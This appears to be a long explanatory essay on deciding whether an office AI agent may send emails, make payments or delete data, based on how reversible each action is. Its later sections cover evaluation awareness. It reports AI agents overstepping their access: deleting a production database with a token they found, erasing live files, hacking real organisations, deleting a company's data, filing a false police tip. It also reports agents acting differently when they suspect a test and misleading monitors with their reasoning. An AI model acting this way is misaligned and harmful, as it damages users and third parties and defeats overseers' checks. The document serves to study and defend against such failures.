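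Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two stronger ones scored lower than before. Five of the six models did worse on the retail tasks, where POLAR most often refused to process returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which are routine customer requests.

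Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search. In a comparison using one of the weaker models, the researchers removed every kind of reversal except exact inverses. The airline tools had no exact inverses, so POLAR refused almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better on these tasks when something stops it from changing bookings.

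The retail results illustrate why a gate should not refuse an action only because nobody can undo it. POLAR's rule refuses a return whatever its *p*, even when the customer has clearly requested it and *p* is very low. With the running example's losses and no chance of recovery, the gate should allow the return whenever *p* is below 1.96%.

Reversibility is more directly useful when someone wants to change course partway through a task. Zhai and colleagues simulated users who revised their instructions after the agent had already taken a conflicting step, for example by asking for an outdoor barbecue after it had arranged an indoor dinner. Their method goes back to the first action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly undone, compensates for it where possible, and continues from there. Over 144 runs for each method, the results scored 3.07 out of 5, compared with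 3.17 for starting again from scratch, a difference that could be chance. The method discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps per run, compared with 11.4 for a restart. The simulated tools came with their reversibility classes already assigned. An office would have to work out those classes itself, and a mistake could lead the agent to rely on a recovery that isn't possible.

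## Sends, payments and deletions worked through

An office agent will eventually email a customer, pay an invoice and delete some files. The company cannot take back an email once it reaches the customer. Some payments can be disputed for months, while others become final within seconds. Deletions are often the easiest of the three to reverse, but only if someone has already set up a way to recover the files.

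### Delaying and recalling email

Most "undo send" buttons work by delaying the message. Gmail waits five seconds by default, and Levine's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (2023) shows how to extend the wait to 30. After that, the sender cannot recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. In classic Outlook, a user can create a rule that holds all outgoing mail for up to 120 minutes, as Microsoft's *Delay or schedule sending email messages* explains. The new version allows only ten seconds, according to Microsoft's support site.

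These delays suit a person who notices a mistake just after clicking Send, but if an agent sends email overnight, nobody is there to click Undo. A delay set in a mail program may also not apply to an agent that sends through the provider's programming interface (API). The office could instead have the gate hold each email for an hour and show the manager the waiting emails. For important messages, the agent can save a draft for a person to send.

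Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, can also delete a message from the recipient's mailbox after delivery. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) reports a success rate above 90%, compared with 40% for an older version that depended on the recipient's copy of Outlook. The newer version also removes messages the recipient has already read, unless an administrator turns this off. By default, it works on messages up to 365 days old, according to Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall*.

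The 90% figure would be a poor estimate of *r*, the chance of reversing a harmful action, because it counts messages that people read before the recall. *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2023) notes that a recall can succeed even if the recipient has already read or printed the message. Copies that the recipient forwarded by hand also survive.

An agent that writes to customers can rarely recall its messages. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, recall works only within one organisation. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* announced an exception that lets an organisation allow chosen outside senders to recall messages from its mailboxes. The feature is off by default, so the office would have to persuade each customer's IT administrator in advance to add it to the list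 of allowed senders.

### What a correction can repair

If an email is merely wrong or unwelcome, a second email can repair much of the damage. If the clean-up wrongly told 212 customers that their accounts had closed, an apology the same morning would satisfy most of them, though a few might already have signed up with a competitor. A correction is less useful once somebody has relied on the mistake. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its website chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares, even though the correct policy was elsewhere on the site.

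Once a stranger has read a customer list, no correction can undo the disclosure. *What is an accidental personal information breach?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives an email to the wrong person as an example. In *Incorrect recipient*, a case from Guernsey's regulator, the ODPA, an organisation emailed someone's sensitive personal information to one of that person's acquaintances, asked the acquaintance to delete it and got no reply. The outcome was better in *Agency averts harm by recalling email*, a case from New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner, but the recipient had already opened the email and it took a staff member's effort to resolve the matter.

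Passwords and access keys are a partial exception, because the company can make them useless after a leak, which it cannot do with a medical history. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells users who have published a secret to revoke or replace it as a first step. It also warns that nobody can remove the data from copies other users have already made, so deleting the secret is not enough. The company still has to find out whether anyone used the key before it was changed.

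The gate should therefore estimate the loss from a leak separately. Suppose a badly worded email costs the office $200 in lost business if nobody corrects it, and a correction that costs $20 in staff time repairs the damage 80% of the time. *L* is then $56. If wrongly blocking an email still costs $20, the gate can allow emails with a risk of harm of up to 26%. Suppose also that one harmful email in 20 leaks the customer list, which costs $20,000 and can't be undone. The average *L* across all harmful emails rises to about $1,053, and the break-even probability falls to 1.9%. By checking for attachments and unfamiliar addresses, the gate could hold the few emails that might leak something and send the rest.

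### Payments that the recipient collects

The chance of getting a payment back depends largely on whether the recipient's bank collects the money or the payer sends it. The recipient's bank collects card payments and direct debits from the payer's bank, and it generally has to return the money if a dispute succeeds, even if its customer has already spent it. A payer who sends a bank transfer or cryptocurrency usually depends on the recipient still having the money.

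A merchant can refund a card payment voluntarily or because the law or its own policy requires it. If the merchant refuses, the cardholder can ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback, which takes the money back through the card network. Visa and Mastercard allow this on set grounds, such as a payment the cardholder did not authorise, goods that never arrived or did not match their description, or a duplicate charge. The usual deadline is 120 days, though some grounds have shorter ones. A chargeback takes some of the cardholder's time but is normally free for them, while the merchant pays a fee and can contest the claim.

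Many of an agent's mistakes would not qualify. If the agent orders 50 chairs instead of five and the shop delivers 50, the shop has done nothing wrong. The office would also struggle to call the payment unauthorised, because it gave the agent the card. US rules define unauthorised use of a credit card as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. The office would have to rely on the shop's returns policy and perhaps pay to ship 45 chairs back. Waghmare and Sufi make the general point that the existence of a refund doesn't show that the remaining costs are limited.

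US law also gives individuals 60 days from the statement to dispute a billing error on a credit card. Most of that protection doesn't cover credit used for business, so the office would depend on the card network's rules and its contract with the issuer.

The Automated Clearing House (ACH) carries most US payroll deposits and direct debits, under rules written by an association called Nacha. If a biller takes money from an individual's account without authorisation, the individual's bank can return the debit for 60 days after it settles. If the account belongs to a company, its bank has to get the return to the biller's bank by the start of the second banking day after settlement. An office that checks its account once a week would usually miss that deadline. Here too, a debit that the agent set up by mistake may count as authorised.

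### Payments that the payer sends

When the office sends money through ACH, its bank can reverse the payment for specified errors, including a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient. The reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement, and Nacha doesn't allow one just because the sender changed its mind. A reversal takes the money from the recipient's account, so it fails if that account is empty or closed. The sender's bank can also ask the recipient's bank to return the money, but that bank may refuse.

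The right to reverse a payment is therefore different from the chance of recovering the money. Suppose the agent sends $3,000 through ACH to the wrong company. The office notices within five banking days 80% of the time, but the money is still in the account in only half of those cases, so *r* in the recovery formula is 0.4. If recovery costs $50, *L* is $1,820 and the break-even probability is 1.1%. Someone who considered only the right to a reversal would set *r* at 0.8, making *L* $640 and the break-even probability 3.0%. The gate would then allow a payment that had a 2% chance of going to the wrong company, when it should have blocked it.

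The sender of a wire transfer, the usual US method for large and urgent payments, has very little time to cancel it. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the sender can cancel without the bank's agreement only if the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order. After that, the bank has to agree. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the payment, the order can be cancelled only if it was unauthorised or resulted from certain mistakes, such as a duplicate payment or a payment to someone not entitled to it. Even then, the recipient's bank has to recover the money from the recipient, and the sender may have to cover the banks' losses and expenses.

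A correct name gives little protection against a wrong account number. The recipient's bank can generally rely on the number alone unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. If the agent copies a fraudster's account number from a forged invoice, the payment may go through even though it names the real supplier.

Instant payments leave even less time, because the two US systems, RTP and FedNow, make a transfer final within seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the sender has no general right to have it returned.

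No bank or administrator can cancel a payment in Bitcoin or a similar cryptocurrency after the network has confirmed it. Before the first confirmation, which takes about ten minutes on average for Bitcoin, the sender may be able to replace the payment by offering a higher fee. Afterwards, only the recipient can send the money back. The issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze tokens held at an address, which may stop a thief from spending them but doesn't by itself return them to the sender.

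In some places, a victim can get compensation even if nobody recovers the money. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse individuals and very small businesses tricked into sending domestic transfers, up to £85,000 per claim and subject to conditions. The scheme might cover a small office that paid a forged invoice, but it would not cover a payment the agent sent to the wrong account by mistyping a number.

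### Using a hold to create an undo window

The office can cancel a payment that it has not yet sent, so a hold gives even a wire transfer an undo window. Suppose the agent proposes a $3,000 wire that has a 2% risk of being harmful and can't be recovered once sent. Allowing it loses $60 on average, while blocking it loses $19.60. If the gate holds the payment until the next morning, the delay costs $1. If a staff member then reviews it, and such reviews catch 90% of harmful payments, the expected loss falls to $7, including the delay.

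The calculation is the same as for a sandboxed run, with a staff member's check as the test. Holding the payment is better than blocking it only if the check catches at least 69% of harmful payments. If nobody checks the payment during the hold, the same payment goes out a day late and the office loses $61 on average. The staff member should therefore have a specific check to do, such as phoning the supplier.

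Many business bank accounts can enforce this arrangement by letting one user prepare a payment and requiring another to release it. If the agent has permission only to prepare payments, it can't skip the hold, whether by mistake or because someone planted instructions in an invoice. For very small payments, a spending limit is probably enough, because the staff time spent reviewing them would cost more than the expected loss.

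### Deletions and how long they can be undone

Soft deletion hides an item at first and erases it later. Gmail keeps deleted messages in its Trash folder for 30 days, and Microsoft's SharePoint keeps deleted files for 93 days. An agent with permission to empty the trash can erase them sooner.

Versioned storage keeps earlier copies of a file when someone changes or deletes it. In Amazon's S3, an ordinary deletion in a versioned store adds a marker that hides the file, and removing the marker brings the file back. A deletion request that names a version deletes that version permanently. The office can let the agent make ordinary deletions but deny it permission to delete versions. The office should also check how long the store keeps old versions, because many companies set them to expire to save money.

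A snapshot records a whole disk or database at one moment. Amazon's managed database service, RDS, combines snapshots with a log of later changes, so a customer can restore most kinds of database to almost any moment within a retention period of up to 35 days. The default period is seven days if someone creates the database in Amazon's web console, but only one day if a program creates it through the API. An office that let an agent set up its database could therefore have much less time to undo a mistake than it expected.

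RDS restores the data into a new database and leaves the existing one unchanged. The office could copy the 212 deleted accounts from the restored version without losing orders that arrived after the deletion.

### How PocketOS lost its database

A single request can delete both data and its backups. In April 2026, PocketOS, a rental-software company, lost access to both this way in nine seconds. Accounts of the case conflict, but statements from the company's founder and its hosting provider, Railway, establish most of the sequence of events. The founder's statement is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Railway's is Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

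PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, when it ran into a credentials problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a Railway access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a deletion request directly to Railway's API. The volume held the production database. Crane quotes the agent as writing afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so even a careful reader might not have realised that it referred to live data.

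Crane had created the token to manage website domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The two statements differ on whether its access could have been limited. According to Crane, Railway gave every token full access. Abdelwahab writes that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that the setup process did not make the choice clear. The PocketOS token had access to the whole account. A narrower token might have kept the agent out of production. It might not have if the token was meant for production domains, because the limits Abdelwahab describes are by project and environment, not by type of operation.

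Railway let customers undo a volume deletion within 48 hours if they made it in the dashboard, but the agent made its deletion through the API, where it took effect immediately. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the same deletion was restorable in the dashboard and hard to recover through the API. An operator who had tested recovery only in the dashboard would have badly misjudged *r*.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and quoted Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. Railway eventually recovered all the data, so Crane was wrong to think that no recent copy existed,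 but only Railway could reach that copy.

The recovery came too late to prevent much of the harm. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. PocketOS had gone back to the three-month-old backup, and rental businesses faced customers whose bookings had disappeared. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, three days after the deletion, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

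Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to the backups. This is a large improvement with little downside for customers, but an office that is closed at weekends could still miss a window that runs from Friday evening to Sunday evening. It should have deletion notices sent to someone who will read them. Crane also asked providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, and to publish how long recovery takes. Published recovery times would help operators estimate the cost of an outage.

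### Backups that the agent cannot reach

Deleting a test copy can also delete the original if the two are still linked. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The developer has since lost or removed the post. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the agent was supposed to test repairs on copies, not the originals. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere. When the agent cleared the test folder, it followed these pointers and deleted the live files along with about 7,300 files it was meant to remove.

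The deletion also destroyed the stored contents of the project's Git history, but the list of file names survived. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. The details come from one developer's account. Before running a deletion on a copy, the operator should check that nothing in the copy points back to the original.

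The office also needs at least one backup that the agent's credentials cannot delete. It could copy the customer database every night to a separate account whose password is not stored anywhere the agent can read. S3's strictest lock mode prevents everyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a protected version of a file before a set date. Locked backups cost money to store and can make it harder to erase personal data when a customer asks.

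Rehearsals should cover the loss of the whole database as well as a few records. Restoring deleted rows 29 times out of 29 doesn't show whether the office could recover from a deleted disk. In the table below, the payment terms are for the United States, and the deletion windows are examples that the office should check against its own settings.

| Action | Class | Undo window | Who can reverse it | Cheapest useful change |
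|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a colleague | Reversible until someone reads it | Up to 365 days by default in Exchange Online | The sender, through the company's mail service | Delay sending |
| Unwelcome email to a customer | Compensable | None after delivery, in most cases | Nobody, though the sender can correct it | Save as a draft, or hold for an hour |
| Email that discloses private data | Irreversible | None once someone reads it | Nobody, though the company can replace leaked passwords | Hold emails with attachments or new recipients |
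| Card payment | Compensable on limited grounds | Usually 120 days for a chargeback | The merchant, or the card issuer under network rules | Draft the order for a person to place |
| ACH debit from a company account | Compensable if unauthorised | Until the start of the second banking day after settlement | The company's bank | Hold new debit authorisations for approval |
| ACH credit | Compensable if the money is still there | Five banking days for specified errors | The sender's bank, if the recipient's account has the money | Hold until the next day and check the payee |
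| Wire or instant transfer | Usually irreversible | Until the bank accepts a wire; seconds for an instant transfer | The recipient, or its bank in limited cases | Require a second person to release it |
| Cryptocurrency payment | Irreversible | Until the network confirms it, at most | The recipient | Hold for a second signature |
| Deleting a file | Reversible while a copy remains | 93 days in SharePoint; until versions expire in S3 | Anyone with permission to restore it | Soft delete or versioning |
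| Deleting database records | Reversible while a usable backup remains | 1 to 35 days in RDS with automatic backups on | Anyone with permission to restore a backup | Soft delete, with longer backup retention |
| Deleting a whole database or volume | Reversible only if a separate copy or delay exists | 48 hours at Railway | The customer during the delay; afterwards perhaps only the host | Soft delete, plus a backup in another account |

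## How agents behave when they believe they are in a test

A sandboxed run can mislead the operator if the agent chooses each call as it goes and behaves differently because it believes its actions have no real effects. Test recognition, often called evaluation awareness, is an agent's belief, right or wrong, that it is in a test or simulation.

### Four combinations of setting and belief

The setting can be a test or real, and the agent can believe it is in either one. In this table, a setting is real if actions there can affect outside people or systems, even if the person running it considers it an exercise.

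| Setting | The agent believes it is in a test | The agent believes the setting is real |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Correct. The agent may be more careful than usual, or more reckless, so the trial can mislead. | Mistaken. The trial is a good guide to what the agent would do on the real system. |
| Real | Mistaken. The agent may do damage that it would otherwise have avoided. | Correct. This is ordinary work. |

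Suppose the office lets its agent tidy a copy of the customer database step by step. An agent that suspects a test might check every account for open contracts, which it would not do on the real database. The trial would then miss harm that the real run would cause. If the detection rate fell from 80% to 50%, the expected loss from sandboxing would rise from $5.98 to $11.98. Another agent might decide that the copy is disposable and delete every doubtful account, when on the real database it would ask the manager first. The gate would then block harmless work. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 30%, the expected loss would be $10.88. The operator therefore needs to know both how often the agent believes it is in a test and how that belief changes its behaviour.

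Test designers work hard to make agents mistake a test for real work, because that mistake helps the operator. Mistaking real work for a test is dangerous, as PocketOS found when its agent apparently took live data for staging data.

### What agents write about their surroundings

The simplest way to measure test recognition is to read what an agent writes while it works. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) did this with six models that advised or controlled a simulated robot. Each of the eleven tasks paired an innocent instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, someone wants a knife moved off a chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. The model gave one answer in the single-turn settings. In the closed-loop settings, it issued one command at a time and received the result of each.

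Among the hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of closed-loop ones. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, an agent that always suspected a test would act unsafely only about three-fifths as often in a trial as it would if it suspected nothing.

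These figures show only a correlation, because Alt did not control which episodes made a model suspect a test. Both suspicion and safe behaviour were more common in the single-turn settings, and that alone could produce much of the gap. Suppose a model acted unsafely in 20% of single-turn episodes and 60% of closed-loop ones, whether or not it suspected a test. SayDo has four single-turn settings, with a suspicion rate of 19%, and two closed-loop settings, with a rate of 6%. The model would then act unsafely in 25% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 35% of the others.

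The tasks themselves could have the same effect. In early versions of SayDo, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so an obvious danger may prompt both suspicion and refusal. Suspicion can also encourage a harmful action. In one episode, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer. It then decided the test probably called for obedience and poured bleach into acid.

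The result can also depend on which of the agent's writings researchers read. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat, where they received hostile messages meant to persuade them to switch it off. In early runs, agents reported that they were in a simulation, so Habdank corrected the details that had revealed it. Afterwards, words such as "simulation" appeared in only three written reports across 672 episodes, and the agent did not claim to be in a simulation in any of the three.

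Where Habdank could record the agents' reasoning, it differed from their reports. Before the first hostile message arrived, Grok 4.7 used such words in its reasoning in 54 of 72 episodes (75%), compared with 8% for Grok 4.6 and between 3% and 34% for three versions of GPT-6. None of the written reports used the words at that stage. A report that didn't mention a simulation was therefore no evidence that the agent's reasoning hadn't mentioned one. The repairs changed what agents wrote in their reports, but this doesn't show that the agents came to believe the habitat was real.

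Mentioning a simulation did not stop Grok 4.7 from cutting life support. It did so in all six episodes where its instructions presented the hostile messages as its own assignment, and in five of those it had already mentioned a simulation. It never cut life support when the instructions presented the same messages as coming from a peer, though it again mentioned a simulation in five of six episodes. The stated source of the messages clearly mattered. The study provides little evidence about how test recognition affected this model, because so few episodes lacked a mention of a simulation.

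In 2025, Anthropic already treated a model's silence as weak evidence that it did not suspect a test. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests from its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes. The model had often written that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also suspected this when it did not say so.

### Four incidents on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes Claude models that made the dangerous mistake of treating a real system as a test. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during exercises that Anthropic ran to measure their hacking skills. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of data by attacking a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access,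 but a setup error had left them connected.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It argued that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because of a false belief that was arguably reasonable given what they had been told.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) added a fourth incident and revised this explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now identified two failings in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing the task even though doing so could cause harm.

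The four models made different mistakes:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code that 15 outside systems installed. It usually described its surroundings as simulated.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems after concluding that it was in a replica of the internet.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It copied and deleted the company's data.
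- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside party's machine that it took to be part of the exercise. It had tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work.

Only Mythos 5 and the research model reasoned that their surroundings were simulated. The other two misjudged which systems they had permission to attack, which an agent can do even when it correctly treats its surroundings as real.

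In these exercises, the models had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards it adds to released models. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. An agent tidying a database has no instruction to attack anything, but it could still mistake live records for a copy.

### Asking the model and reading its internal activity

Researchers can also stop a recorded session, insert a question, and see how the model answers. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, asking whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to publishing the code, it acknowledged possible real effects in up to 88% of its answers. When it published the code, the figure was close to zero, even though there was more evidence by then that the systems were real.

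The wording of the questions mattered too, and a single direct question would have given the wrong impression of either Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when the researchers described its answer as a private note. Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation in 75% of its answers, but when the researchers then asked who had given the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none.

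The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the session on its own. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% as real. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to say whether the evidence was real, while the original model did not address this 27% of the time. But in 72% of cases it described real evidence as simulated, so it probably could have recognised that the evidence was real but failed to do so in context.

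Some researchers use tools that translate a model's internal activity into words to look for signs that it recognizes a test. At 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, one such tool's output described the surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up explanations.

Anthropic now uses its models' internal activity in routine audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found that recognising a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit sessions with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the behaviour changed or by how much. An operator would need to know both in order to adjust the detection and false-alarm rates. If recognising the test made the model more careful in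 most of those sessions, the audits would make it look safer than it is.

### Changing the evidence and replaying the session

To predict an agent's behaviour, an operator doesn't need to know what it believes. Researchers can change one piece of evidence in a recorded session, let the model continue many times, and count how often it acts differently. They can then compare the model's statements with its actions.

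When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs of a real system led it to say the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead with the plan in about 45% of replays, much as before. The table gives results from similar experiments on three of the incidents.

| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the system was real | Went ahead about as often as before |
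| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live | Always dropped its original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task | Stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the setting was real | Stopped in every replay, compared with 5.5% without the statement |
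| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Engaged the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | Engaged the target in 23% of replays, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never engaged the target |

Plain statements changed behaviour far more than realistic details did. For Opus 4.7, the statement had to be about permission, because the model had already identified the company as real. The effect of a reminder also faded quickly, even though the reminder was only three turns back and still visible to the model. Summer Yue's agent, by contrast, apparently lost its instruction when the software summarised the session.

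The replays also make one part of the July account less reassuring. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. When the researchers replayed the session from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would take about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. If it tended to repeat its earlier decision to continue, it might not have stopped at all.

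One weakness of these experiments is that each replay starts from a session in which the model has already done questionable things, and it may keep doing them partly because of that history. Another is that, in the longer replays, a different model generates the responses from outside systems.

A model's false account of its surroundings can also mislead a checker that reads it. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a model that reviews sessions afterwards, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Claude Code's classifier, which doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's actions. This is perhaps because the research model's session looked like an ordinary exercise and Anthropic had told the classifier to allow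 those.

### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

To test newer models, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

In every harmful run, the model had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but concluded that the people were bots or actors. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and they did less harm even when they reached that conclusion.

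The rates are hard to apply elsewhere because the models were right that they were in a simulation. A model that does harm only when it correctly recognises a simulation might do none on a real system. But the original incidents show that Mythos 5 could mistake the real internet for a simulation and act on that belief. The rates are also probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise, because the model running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The drop from 82% to about 30% is better evidence of improvement than either figure is of how often harm would occur in practice.

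Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because much of their training takes place in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, again correctly, that its surroundings were simulated.

The choice of training tasks seems to affect how biased a model's reasoning is. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 to accept failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. Its employees found a version without that training more usable, and Anthropic released that version, a choice it now considers a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

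### Tests with live connections

The harm in these incidents depended on an open internet connection as well as on the models' reasoning. In some other tests, testers provided the connection deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

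An ordinary practice task can have outside effects too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several less severe cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

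Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Philadelphia police said the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip about two months later, as *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) also reports. The company has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

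We can't tell from the wording of the tip whether the model expected anyone to read it, and the police would have received the same message either way. The office could make a similar mistake by giving its agent a copy of the customer database while leaving the real email tool connected. If the agent then closed 212 accounts in the copy and notified their owners, 212 real customers would be told that their accounts had been closed. The office should disconnect the email tool or replace it with a simulated one before the trial, whether or not it thinks the agent believes it is being tested.

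## Choosing when the agent may recognise the sandbox

Harmful actions that a sandboxed run would normally expose may look harmless if the agent recognises the test. Let *d* be the share of these actions that do. The detection rate then falls from *s* to *s*(1 − *d*). If *d* is 0.5, a sandbox that would have exposed 80% of harmful clean-ups exposes only 40%.

### How much recognition a sandbox can tolerate

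The table shows the effect on the clean-up when its risk is 2%. Blocking it loses $19.60.

| *d* | Detection rate | Loss if sandboxed | *p* after a clean run | Range of *p* in which a run pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | $5.98 | 0.43% | 0.25% to 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | $13.98 | 1.3% | 0.50% to 2.9% |
| 0.8 | 16% | $18.78 | 1.8% | 1.2% to 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 8% | $20.38 | 1.9% | none |

At *d* = 0.9, the gate should block the clean-up without testing it. A test is most valuable at the break-even probability of 1.96%. Even there, to be worth its $1 cost, it must flag harmful actions about 5 percentage points more often than harmless ones. With 5% false alarms, the detection rate must therefore be at least 10%, so the test is worth running only while *d* is below about 87%. This limit is high only because a run is cheap. If each run cost $10, the limit would be about 30%.

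At a 2% risk, cutting *d* by ten percentage points saves $1.60 per clean-up. The office can compare this saving with the cost of making its tests more realistic.

To estimate *d*, the office needs to know how often the agent recognises a test and how often this makes a harmful action look clean. In 6% of episodes in Alt's closed-loop robot tasks, models wrote that they suspected a test. If *d* were 6%, the loss from sandboxing would rise by only 96 cents, but models may recognise tests without writing about it. For a finished script that doesn't check its surroundings, *d* is zero.

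A low *d* can also be misleading if the agents that recognise the copy do the most damage. Suppose one harmful clean-up in 20 comes from an agent with conflicting aims that always recognises the copy, and each of these costs $20,000. Although *d* is only 5%, sandboxing loses $25.78 on average, so the gate should block the clean-up. As with the detection rate, the office should weight *d* by damage.

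If the agent instead takes more risks because it treats the copy as disposable, the false-alarm rate *f* rises. At a 2% risk, sandboxing still beats blocking until *f* reaches about 74%, so this error is much less dangerous than a missed harm. But flags become less informative, and if *f* is 30%, a flagged clean-up has only a 5% chance of being harmful, down from 25%. The manager could repeat the trial and tell the agent to treat every record as live.

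### When a clean run separates good aims from bad

A clean run is evidence of good aims only if an agent with bad aims would find it difficult to produce one, or would have to give something up to do so. Economists study this problem with signalling games, in which one side has private information and the other has to judge that side by its behaviour. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the example of an employer who can't tell which applicants will produce two units of output and which will produce one. Education doesn't change anyone's output in this example, but it costs the more productive applicants half as much as it costs the others.

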